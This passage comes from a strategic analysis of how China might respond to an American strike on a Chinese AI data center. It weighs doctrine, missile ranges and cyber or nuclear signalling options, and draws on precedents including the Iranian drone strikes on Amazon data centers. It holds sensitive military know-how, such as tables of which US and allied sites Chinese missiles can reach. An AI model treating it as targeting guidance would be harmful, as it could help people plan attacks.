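Several other analysts worry more about a Chinese defeat than about strikes on the mainland. The Atlantic Council concludes that a failed invasion could threaten Xi's hold on power, even if the Party survived, and might lead to nuclear first use if he had no way to claim victory. The third volume in the RAND series by Cochran and colleagues examines what could drive China to use nuclear weapons first. Geist and colleagues consider three motives: desperation, fear of losing the weapons, and the wish to send a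 political signal at home.

A strike on one data center with no military role would directly create almost none of these dangers. Talmadge's reasoning and that of Cunningham and Fravel both suggest that China would respond conventionally. Their conclusions would differ more for a long campaign against many sites and the air defenses around them.

Chinese leaders who accepted MAIM's view of the stakes might consider the loss of an AI project comparable in effect to a nuclear strike, though not in deaths. The published texts don't treat AI projects that way, but most of them are older than the MAIM proposal.

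### Early-warning counterstrike

For most of its nuclear history, China planned to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* says that if China has confirmed that the enemy has launched nuclear missiles, it can launch an early-warning counterstrike before they land without violating no first use. The 2025 white paper says that China is improving its early warning and rapid response, but doesn't announce a policy of early-warning counterstrikes.

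According to the Department of Defense, infrared satellites can reportedly spot an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and a command center receives an alert within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then confirm the attack and provide more information. A missile from the continental United States takes about half an hour to reach China, so Chinese leaders might have 25 minutes to decide, and much less if the missile came from a submarine nearby.

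In December 2024, China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training center, which showed that it could launch from silos at the necessary speed. But the Pentagon says only that China "probably made progress" toward this capability in 2024 and will keep refining it for the rest of the decade. The necessary parts exist, but it is much less certain whether China would rely on them for a real decision and how often it keeps warheads on the missiles.

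The satellites look for the heat of a large rocket. American aircraft would probably attack a data center with cruise missiles, which have small jet engines and fly low, so the satellites and distant radars might both miss them. The system would then have little to react to, although air defenses along the route could still raise the alarm. A hypersonic missile launched by a rocket would be easier to detect and to mistake for something worse. Geist and colleagues say the choice of munition can directly affect escalation. In this case, the slower cruise missile might be safer.

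### What China could reach

CNAS's *Avoiding the Brink* (2023) points out that American forces are spread across the sea, allied countries, island territories such as Guam, the states of Hawaii and Alaska, and the continental United States. China's most important military targets, apart from the invasion force, are nearly all on its mainland. China can therefore escalate in several steps before it attacks the American homeland, while the United States must attack China's homeland almost as soon as it escalates.

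After a strike on a data center, China could choose from these steps. The Pentagon's figures for maximum missile ranges give a rough idea of what China could hit with conventional missiles. The distances below are approximate and measured from the nearest point in mainland China or on Hainan island, though the missiles are not necessarily based there.

| Target | Distance | Conventional missile with enough range |
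|---|---|---|
| Okinawa, Japan | 650 km | Several short-range types |
| Tokyo region | 1,100 km | DF-17 and DF-21 |
| Singapore | 2,000 km | DF-26 |
| Guam | 2,900 km | DF-26 |
| Hawaii | 6,600 km | DF-27 |
| Seattle | 7,000 km | DF-27 |
| Memphis, Tennessee | 9,700 km | None |

If China wanted to hit an AI facility in return, some of the biggest American sites, including Colossus 2 in Memphis, would be beyond the range of these missiles because they are in the interior. China could attack many American air bases with conventional weapons more easily than it could attack the most important American AI projects.

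### Bases in Japan and Guam

An attack on an American air base is the most obvious military response. China has hundreds of missiles that can reach Japan. According to the Department of Defense, Chinese strikes would probably be effective at ranges of up to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles (roughly 2,800 to 3,700 kilometers).

Retaliating against the base that launched the strike would fit Chinese doctrine well. If the American bombers had flown from Guam, Beijing could hit the same runway and present this as the counterattack it had always promised. Attacking only that base would show some restraint. But if the bombers had flown from Missouri and refueled over the Pacific, China couldn't reach their home base with conventional missiles. It would have to choose a base that had nothing to do with the strike, and its restraint would be harder for Washington to see.

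Killing American troops would make a second American attack much more likely. A missile fired at Okinawa would also bring Japan into the conflict when Beijing might still hope to keep it out. That may be why some China teams in the wargames spared Japan while the mainland was off limits. Striking Guam would avoid that problem, but Guam is US territory, and the missile with the range to hit it can also carry a nuclear warhead. Attacking an American warship would spare both Japan and Guam, but it might kill hundreds of sailors.

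### Cyberattacks and attacks on satellites

China could also respond with cyberattacks on the United States. Chinese hackers have broken into American critical infrastructure in a campaign known as Volt Typhoon, apparently to prepare for a conflict. The Department of Defense says China can cause at least localized, temporary disruption, such as shutting down a natural gas pipeline for days to weeks. In a war, the first targets would probably include military communications and logistics, and civilian systems of political or economic importance.

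Some American AI facilities burn gas to generate their own electricity, so China could retaliate almost in kind by attacking a gas pipeline, though this might not accomplish much. In the earlier example of a training run on five equal sites, cutting the power to one site for 14 days loses 14 site-days of computing, which the developer can make up in about three days using all five. A Chinese government that had lost an entire data center might not think this was enough.

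A cyberattack that nobody can trace won't restore China's deterrent, because the Americans won't know it was retaliation. If Beijing claims responsibility, it gives up deniability and shows American engineers where to look for its other hackers. Hiring criminals to damage an American data center would have the same problem. Cyberattacks can also spread beyond their targets, and a blackout that killed hospital patients could look worse to Americans than a strike on an air base.

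China has similar options in space. It can jam satellites or blind them with lasers, and the Pentagon thinks China values lasers partly because they can do temporary damage and so help control escalation. Jamming the satellites that guided the American strike would clearly link the response to the strike. The public would see very little of such a response, which makes it easier to keep limited but less useful to leaders who need to show that they responded. It would be much more dangerous if the same satellites also helped warn the United States of a nuclear attack.

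### Missiles against American territory

Until recently, China could threaten Hawaii or Alaska with nuclear missiles but had little conventional ability to strike them. Erickson (2025) lists a conventional version of the DF-27 missile among the most significant disclosures in the latest Pentagon report. The report treats it as a fielded weapon with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers. That is enough to reach Hawaii, Alaska and the Pacific Northwest, where American technology companies have large data centers.

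Wuthnow (2025), in *How China Could Counter U.S. Intervention in War Over Taiwan*, thinks Beijing may find threats against the American homeland especially attractive. It could try to convince Washington that defending Taiwan would expose Americans at home to cyberattacks, conventional missiles and possibly nuclear war, instead of trying to defeat American forces in the Pacific. The strategy depends on a Chinese belief that the United States cares less about Taiwan than China does. Wuthnow warns that Chinese leaders who believe this might also conclude that they could keep a war limited.

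If China lost a data center in Inner Mongolia to an American strike, its closest matching response would be to hit one in Oregon. China could point out that it had struck the same kind of target, also in the opponent's homeland and with few people inside. As reciprocity, the strike might even seem moderate.

Firing a conventionally armed DF-27 at the United States would be one of the most dangerous responses available to China. American satellites would detect an intercontinental missile heading toward the country, and nobody in Washington could be certain that its warhead was conventional. An inland strike on China could create the same uncertainty for Chinese officers, but the DF-27 looks more like a nuclear missile than the weapons used in such a strike would. China also has little practice at long-range conventional attacks, and a missile that missed its target could hit a town. Chinese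 leaders would probably gain more from the threat of the DF-27 than from firing one.

### American data centers abroad

American companies operate data centers in Japan, Singapore, Malaysia and other countries within range of Chinese missiles. Striking one would destroy American property and computing power without hitting US territory. Iran attacked Amazon facilities in the Gulf in 2026, which shows that a state might do this. China could describe the attack as a data center for a data center, so the limit on its retaliation would be fairly easy to understand.

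A host country such as Singapore would regard a missile strike on its territory as an attack on itself, whoever owned the building. China has spent years cultivating Southeast Asian governments and presents itself as a defender of sovereignty. A strike would sacrifice much of the resulting goodwill and credibility for a target of modest value. Chinese companies also rent computing power in the region, so the attack might destroy servers they use. A cyberattack on the same site would do less diplomatic damage and could still be disruptive.

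For these reasons, a strike on a data center in a neutral country seems unlikely. A strike on one in Japan is more plausible if the war already includes attacks on American bases there, but by then choosing a data center as the target would matter less.

### Action against Taiwan

Beijing often responds to other governments' actions by putting pressure on Taiwan. When the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan in August 2022, China fired several ballistic missiles into the surrounding waters, at least four of which flew over the island. According to the Department of Defense, at least 182 military aircraft also entered Taiwan's air defense zone. A strike on a Chinese data center would be a far more serious provocation than a visit.

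The Pentagon describes a range of options for China, including limited strikes and cyberattacks meant to frighten Taiwan into negotiations, a campaign of missile and air strikes on government and military targets, a blockade lasting weeks or months, and an invasion. China could also seize one of the small islands that Taiwan governs near the mainland coast.

A blockade of Taiwan could hurt American AI more than bombing a data center would. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that American AI companies use, and stopping its exports would affect all of their projects over time. Beijing could therefore retaliate for the AI strike and advance its claim to Taiwan in one operation. The chip shortage would take months to develop, though, and would damage China's economy along with everyone else's.

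The main drawback of invading Taiwan in retaliation is that China may not be ready. The Department of Defense says that Chinese leaders remained unsure in 2024 whether their forces could seize Taiwan while fighting the United States, and that China's navy almost certainly lacked enough transport for a large landing. An invasion prompted by an American strike would probably come at a worse time than one Beijing had planned. Large exercises around the island, or a partial blockade that China could tighten later, would avoid much of this risk, but they would still punish Taiwan for an attack that it didn't carry out and may have opposed.

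### Nuclear signals

China could remind the United States of its nuclear weapons without using them. In September 2024, it launched an unarmed intercontinental missile about 11,000 kilometers into the Pacific. The Department of Defense says the Chinese military regards such launches as an option for medium- to high-intensity nuclear deterrence during a crisis or war. In July 2026, a Chinese submarine fired a missile more than 7,200 kilometers, which Kristensen and colleagues call the first maximum-range test of that missile type.

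Moving warheads out of storage would be another signal. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026) cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate that China has only about 34 warheads deployed. American intelligence would probably notice a rapid increase, and China may want it to.

These steps are compatible with no first use, although they are harder to reconcile with the white paper's claim that China has never used nuclear weapons to threaten other countries. They also let Beijing warn Washington without killing anyone. But a test launch during a war could look like a real attack for several minutes, and warheads on launchers are easier for an enemy to find than warheads deep in storage. Washington might also not believe the signal. In the CNAS exercises, neither side believed that the other would carry out its nuclear threats.

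The Pentagon also thinks China is probably developing nuclear weapons with yields below 10 kilotons, less than the Hiroshima bomb. These weapons would let China respond in a limited way to a limited nuclear attack. They would also make it easier for China to use a nuclear weapon first if its leaders ever decided to, but nothing in the official texts suggests that the loss of a data center would justify using one first.

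### What Chinese writers say about AI and war

The Chinese government appears to have made no public statement on MAIM and has no known doctrine for responding to attacks on computing centers. Chinese military writers have paid more attention to what American AI could do to China's nuclear missiles. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) summarizes a *New York Times* investigation of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, many of which express concern that AI will help the United States find and destroy China's missiles.

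Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that the United States could use AI to make a nuclear decision in 90 seconds or less, instead of the usual 15 to 30 minutes. Other studies examine how AI could help missiles get past defenses and how it could amplify false information. La Nouvelle Tribune cautions that the investigation reports fears and forecasts. The investigation doesn't show that AI can already locate mobile or hidden Chinese missiles, and it includes no official statement from Beijing.

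Chinese officers who expect American AI to threaten their nuclear forces might see an American strike on Chinese AI as an attempt to preserve that nuclear advantage. They might then treat the strike as part of a nuclear strategy when deciding how to respond, even if the data center had no nuclear role.

China would also have a military reason to attack American data centers. Chinese doctrine treats war as a contest between whole systems, in which the weaker side looks for points whose loss would disrupt the rest. A data center that helps the United States find Chinese missiles would be an obvious target. The Chinese studies therefore suggest that China could strike the same data centers to protect its missiles, a more ordinary motive than MAIM's and one that would remain even if neither country were trying to build superintelligence.

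### The likely range of responses

China would very likely respond in some way. Its government has promised for decades to counterattack and would find it hard to do nothing after a public American strike, especially one that killed Chinese citizens. Chinese leaders could use censorship to limit public anger about an explosion in a remote area, but that would be difficult if the US president had announced the attack on television, which a president trying to deter other AI projects would want to do.

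Beijing would probably start with steps that carry little military risk. It could break off talks, restrict exports of minerals that American chipmakers need and raise the readiness of its forces. It often closes military channels when relations are bad. In late 2024, it rejected a meeting with the US defense secretary and ignored a call request from the top US military officer. US officials might therefore be unable to reach their Chinese counterparts when they most wanted to explain the strike.

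These measures alone would look weak after a bombing. If the bombing came in peacetime, Beijing would most plausibly add some mix of cyberattacks, pressure on Taiwan and a limited attack on an American base or ship. An attack that killed Americans would fit the official formula best, but cyberattacks and a show of force around Taiwan would fit war control better because Beijing could adjust them as it learned more. Published doctrine is not enough to predict with confidence which Xi would prefer.

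During an invasion, with American bases already under attack, China might retaliate by attacking more of them, and it could be impossible to tell which missiles were a response to the data center strike. During a blockade with fighting only at sea, retaliation could be clearer and more consequential, because a strike on Guam or Okinawa would break a limit that China had been observing.

The decision would also depend on who was advising Xi. The Pentagon thinks his purge of senior officers may have made China's leaders doubt the missile force's readiness. A leader with such doubts might prefer cyberattacks, or he might order a larger salvo to ensure that some missiles worked. American planners could not count on a quick response or one proportionate to the strike. Beijing could wait several weeks, move its forces into position and then act against Taiwan.

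## What past attacks on homelands, nuclear programs and data centers show

The decision Beijing would face has no direct precedent, because no nuclear superpower is known to have attacked another nuclear-armed country's AI program. But countries have fired conventional weapons at nuclear powers, bombed their rivals' nuclear programs and, since March 2026, attacked data centers. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both considered bombing China's nuclear program, but neither did.

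### Ukraine's attacks inside Russia

Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 it has attacked Russian air bases, refineries and ammunition depots, mainly to weaken the invasion. In August 2024 its troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region. Russia, which has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, has not responded with a nuclear weapon.

Some of the targets belonged to Russia's nuclear forces. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a radar at Armavir that warns of incoming nuclear missiles, and Ukraine reportedly attacked a second one near Orsk. American officials objected that these radars had no part in the war and that Moscow might think its nuclear deterrent was under attack. A Ukrainian official replied that Russia used them to track Ukrainian drones and missiles.

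On June 1, 2025, Ukraine launched 117 drones from trucks parked near several Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia. The drones hit nuclear-capable bombers of the types Russia had used to fire cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials thought the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten of them. Russia then fired hundreds of drones and missiles at Ukraine, but it had been doing that for years, so it is hard to say how much was retaliation.

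Russia's 2020 nuclear policy allowed nuclear use if an enemy attacked sites that Russia needed for a nuclear response. The attacks on the radars and bombers arguably met that condition, but Russia didn't use nuclear weapons. That is mildly reassuring about how nuclear powers behave. However, China has already promised restraint in its published policy, and the Russian case isn't evidence of whether Beijing would keep that promise.

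American officials seem to have worried most about nuclear use in the autumn of 2022, when Russian troops were retreating in southern Ukraine, and less after the later attacks on Russian bombers. This fits the CSIS-MIT wargames, where China teams cared more about losing on Taiwan than about strikes on the mainland.

Ukraine's strikes on Russia are a poor guide to how China would react to American strikes, because the attacker is different. Russian officers know that a Ukrainian drone can't be the start of an attempt to destroy Russia's nuclear forces, but Chinese officers couldn't be so sure about an American missile. The United States took this difference seriously, and didn't let Ukraine fire American weapons into Russia until May 2024, or longer-range American missiles until that November. Within days of the first long-range strikes, Russia fired a new nuclear-capable missile with conventional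 warheads at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The United States would have stronger reasons to hesitate before firing its own missiles at China than it had over Ukraine's use of them.

### The India-Pakistan fighting of May 2025

In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, and on May 7 it struck nine sites, some in Pakistan's Punjab province, that it linked to militant groups. Soon afterwards, Indian officers told their Pakistani counterparts that India had avoided military targets.

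The message didn't prevent retaliation. Pakistan shot down some of the Indian aircraft, both sides sent drones across the border, and within three days they were hitting each other's air bases. India struck Nur Khan, a base close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials announced a meeting of the body that controls those weapons, but the defense minister then denied that one was taking place. The fighting stopped on May 10, after American officials telephoned both governments.

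This case is the better of the two comparisons for a strike on China, because both countries had nuclear weapons and each bombed the other's territory. It shows that such an exchange can end without nuclear use. It also suggests that an attacker who hits a narrow set of targets and explains its reasons should still expect a conventional response, which may escalate quickly.

India and Pakistan had some advantages in ending their 2025 clash, however. They had exchanged air strikes in 2019, so both had recent experience of how such a clash ends, and in 2025 both could tell their publics that they had won. They also had a powerful outsider to press them to stop. The United States and China have never traded air strikes on each other's territory, and it isn't obvious who would press them to stop.

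### Preventive strikes on nuclear programs

A strike on an AI project, unlike these attacks, would aim to stop a rival from building something. Israel had that aim on June 7, 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Iraq was fighting Iran at the time and did not retaliate militarily.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor made Iraq's nuclear program more dangerous. Before the attack, Iraq had been moving toward the ability to build a bomb but had not firmly decided to build one, and inspectors and French technicians had access to the reactor. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein committed far more money and people to a secret program that enriched uranium at other sites. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended that program.

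Something similar could happen in China. If leaders there regarded a big training run as ordinary industrial policy and the United States bombed it, they would learn that Washington thought the technology decisive. They could then turn a commercial project into a secret state one.

Israel's attack on Syria went better. On September 6, 2007, its aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was building at Al Kibar with North Korean help. President Bush had declined to order a U.S. strike. Israel said nothing in public, reasoning that silence would let Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, avoid a humiliating choice between going to war and looking weak. Assad denied that the building was a reactor, cleared the site and did not retaliate. There is no good evidence that Syria rebuilt, and civil war broke out there four years later.

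Silence worked in Syria because hardly anyone knew about the reactor. A president who bombed a leading Chinese data center would have trouble keeping the attack quiet, since the data center's customers and satellite companies would notice. Silence would also do nothing to deter other AI projects. Syria depended on foreigners for its reactor, while China has its own engineers and a large computing industry.

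In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, scientists and commanders. The United States joined on June 22, when seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 very large conventional bombs on the enrichment sites at Fordow and Natanz and cruise missiles hit a third site at Isfahan. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in a preliminary report that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, the Pentagon later estimated one to two years, and the CIA's director spoke of years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

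Part of the uncertainty was about roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that inspectors could no longer locate. Strikes on AI facilities face the same problem. The most valuable product of a long effort may be small enough to move before an attack, and copying a model's weights is much easier than hiding canisters of uranium.

Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel but responded to the United States with restraint. After giving warning, it fired 14 missiles at an American air base in Qatar, killing nobody, and a ceasefire followed the next day. Supporters of limited strikes could hardly have hoped for a better result.

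It didn't last, and the United States and Israel began a much larger war on February 28, 2026. *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says the war was over Iran's alleged development of a nuclear program. The opening attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A month later Israel was bombing nuclear facilities again, and Tehran promised that its response would "no longer be an eye for an eye" (Gambrell and Rising, 2026, *Israel strikes Iran's nuclear facilities as Tehran vows retaliation*). Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. It also sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the United Arab Emirates (UAE) alone, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. It is unclear how much this second campaign delayed the nuclear program, and the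 campaign had too many other aims to be a good test of preventive bombing anyway.

The attackers also couldn't destroy Iran's means of retaliation. Israel said it had carried out more than 600 strikes on ballistic missile sites by late March, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, March 24, 2026* (2026). Iran was still firing at American bases in July. China has far more missiles and better air defenses than Iran, and it can launch nuclear weapons at American cities.

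These cases are more useful for judging how much strikes delay a program than how a country would retaliate. None of the targeted countries had a nuclear weapon, and Iraq and Syria were in no position to fight a war with Israel. The one clear success in delaying a program was against a single, secret site built with foreign help. Iran had several sites and its own experts, and the attackers struck it again within nine months.

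### American and Soviet plans against China's nuclear program

The nearest precedents involving China are two attacks on its nuclear program that were considered in 1963 but never carried out. President Kennedy was so worried about a Chinese bomb that he had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about preventing one, possibly by force. Khrushchev wasn't interested. That September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, went to Washington and proposed commando raids on Chinese nuclear sites, so the questions of Taiwan and China's strategic programs already overlapped.

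William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson used declassified records to reconstruct the American debate over attacking China's nuclear program. A State Department study argued that a strike would only delay China, that American intelligence probably hadn't found all the important sites, and that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risk. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. They added that if the United States were already fighting China for other reasons, it should look closely at hitting the nuclear facilities, which implies that a war would make such a strike easier to justify.

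China tested its first bomb a month later. American analysts had expected it to contain plutonium and had suspected a site at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, of producing it. The bomb instead contained enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, in Gansu, which they didn't think was ready. An attack on Baotou alone would have missed the source of the bomb's material. Inner Mongolia and Gansu now both have national computing hubs, and satellite photographs reveal even less about a training run than they did about a uranium plant.

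By 1969 China had a handful of nuclear weapons. After Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River that March, Soviet officials began hinting at an attack on Chinese nuclear sites. In August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. The Nixon administration made clear that it would not approve.

Chinese leaders took the threat very seriously. They agreed to border talks in the autumn, but they put their small nuclear force on alert and left Beijing for fear of a surprise attack during the negotiations. The threat got China to negotiate about the border, but it did not stop China from building nuclear weapons, and it helped push the country toward the United States.

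This is discouraging for MAIM, although its supporters could say the stakes are different. Americans in 1964 thought they could live with a Chinese bomb because they could deter its use, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors fear an AI system that would make deterrence impossible. But the practical objections raised in 1964, that a strike might miss important sites and would only gain time, apply almost unchanged to an AI project. China could also do far more damage in return today than in 1964, when its arsenal was nonexistent or tiny.

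### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, the day after the war with Iran began, Iranian drones directly hit two data centers in the UAE run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. The drones damaged the buildings and cut the power, and water used to put out the fires ruined more equipment. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

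Amazon divides each of its regions into at least three zones with separate power and cooling, so that customers can keep working if one fails. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the UAE. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reported that about 60 AWS services went down or worked badly. Banking, payment and delivery apps failed in parts of the region. WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) noted that the disruption was local, unlike some worldwide outages caused by software faults.

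Iran kept attacking Amazon for months and gave a different reason almost every time.

| Date in 2026 | Amazon sites attacked | Reason Iran gave |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Two in the UAE, one in Bahrain | To find out how the Bahrain site supported enemy military and intelligence work |
| April 1 | Bahrain | Retaliation for assassinations |
| July 21 | Bahrain | Retaliation for US strikes on the construction site of a nuclear power plant; Amazon's services to US military intelligence |
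| July 24 | Bahrain | Retaliation for the latest US attacks |

The first of these explanations came from Iran's Fars News Agency, as quoted in Kahn's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). The US military does use AWS, including to run Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence work. But *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense institute RUSI, calls it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether these sites did any military computing. It suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf and make ordinary people feel the effects of the war. Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* reported the April explanation, and L'Orient Today's *Iran military says attacked US bases in Jordan, Kuwait* (2026) reported the July 24 one.

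The best explanation for the shifting reasons is that data centers had become a convenient target for retaliation of any kind. They were American, expensive and within range, and a military excuse was always available. China might find American data centers in Asia attractive targets for the same reasons, despite the diplomatic consequences.

Iran also threatened an AI facility to protect its electricity supply. On April 3, an officer of its Revolutionary Guard threatened to destroy Stargate, the huge AI campus that OpenAI and its partners planned in Abu Dhabi. According to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026), the threat depended on whether the United States attacked Iranian power plants. The Next Web (2026) called Stargate the first specific facility the Guard had singled out in this way. There is no sign that Iran cared what models Stargate might train.

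The damage lasted much longer than the first reports suggested. On September 15, AWS said it couldn't recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). It was still working on the other two zones. Most customers had already moved, many using backups.

The Gulf attacks are useful evidence about the physical effects of a strike. In the earlier example of a training run on five equal sites, repairs took 60 days. If they took more than six months, as in the Gulf, they would come too late to shorten the run unless the attacker had destroyed at least three of the five sites. But Amazon was trying to repair commercial buildings in a war zone, and Iran kept attacking one of them. If the Chinese government wanted to get a single project running again, it could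 probably do so faster, provided it had spare chips. Losing data would also matter less to an AI developer with backups, which Amazon's more careful customers had.

The attacks also changed how Gulf governments plan to build data centers. The UAE is considering whether to spread the Stargate project across the country, put parts of it underground and protect it with interceptors, according to BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*, which cites Reuters. Iraq did much the same with its nuclear work after the strike on its Osirak reactor. An initial strike on a Chinese data center would probably lead China to take similar measures, making later strikes harder.

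### The American response and the strike on Iran's AI platform

The United States did not announce a separate response to the attacks on Amazon. US Central Command (CENTCOM) gave other provocations as the reasons for its strikes. Its *U.S. Forces Finish Latest Round of Strikes Against Iran* (2026) cites Iranian attacks on merchant ships, and its *U.S. Strikes IRGC Targets After Attempted Iranian Attacks* (2026) cites missiles fired at American troops. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) says the United States responded by attacking an Iranian data center, which it does not name.

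On March 11, a strike hit the Tehran data center of Bank Sepah, which pays the salaries of Iran's armed forces. The Jerusalem Post predicted that the damage would delay those payments. A military spokesman then claimed a "free hand" to attack economic targets in the region, according to IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026). The strike seemed to widen the war, or at least gave Iran an excuse to widen it.

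On April 6, an American-Israeli strike destroyed the computing center of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. *Sharif University damaged in US-Israeli attacks on Iran*, from the partisan news agency Shafaqna, describes the center as the core of Iran's national AI platform. As in a strike on Chinese AI facilities, the attackers had nuclear weapons and the building housed an AI program, but Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons.

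However, the strike on Sharif does not appear to have been an attempt to stop Iranian AI. The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) reports that Israel had said it would attack alleged military infrastructure inside universities. Western governments had already sanctioned Sharif over suspected military and nuclear work. Iran was also nowhere near superintelligence, so the strike can't show how a government reacts when it loses a project it expects to decide its future.

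In an open letter, the president of Sharif University of Technology (2026) mourned the loss of decades of research data. He called the strike an attack on knowledge and said it was one of more than thirty on educational institutions in five weeks. He did not mention AI. If American missiles hit a computing center in China that also served universities, Beijing could make the same complaint to the same audience, whatever Washington said about dangerous models.

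Iran doesn't seem to have retaliated specifically for the strike on Sharif, and a ceasefire began within days. The case resembles the last of the five situations compared earlier, in which a data center is one of hundreds of targets in a bombing campaign already under way. It provides some evidence that a strike can go almost unnoticed in those circumstances, but not about what would happen if the data center were the first building in China that American missiles hit.
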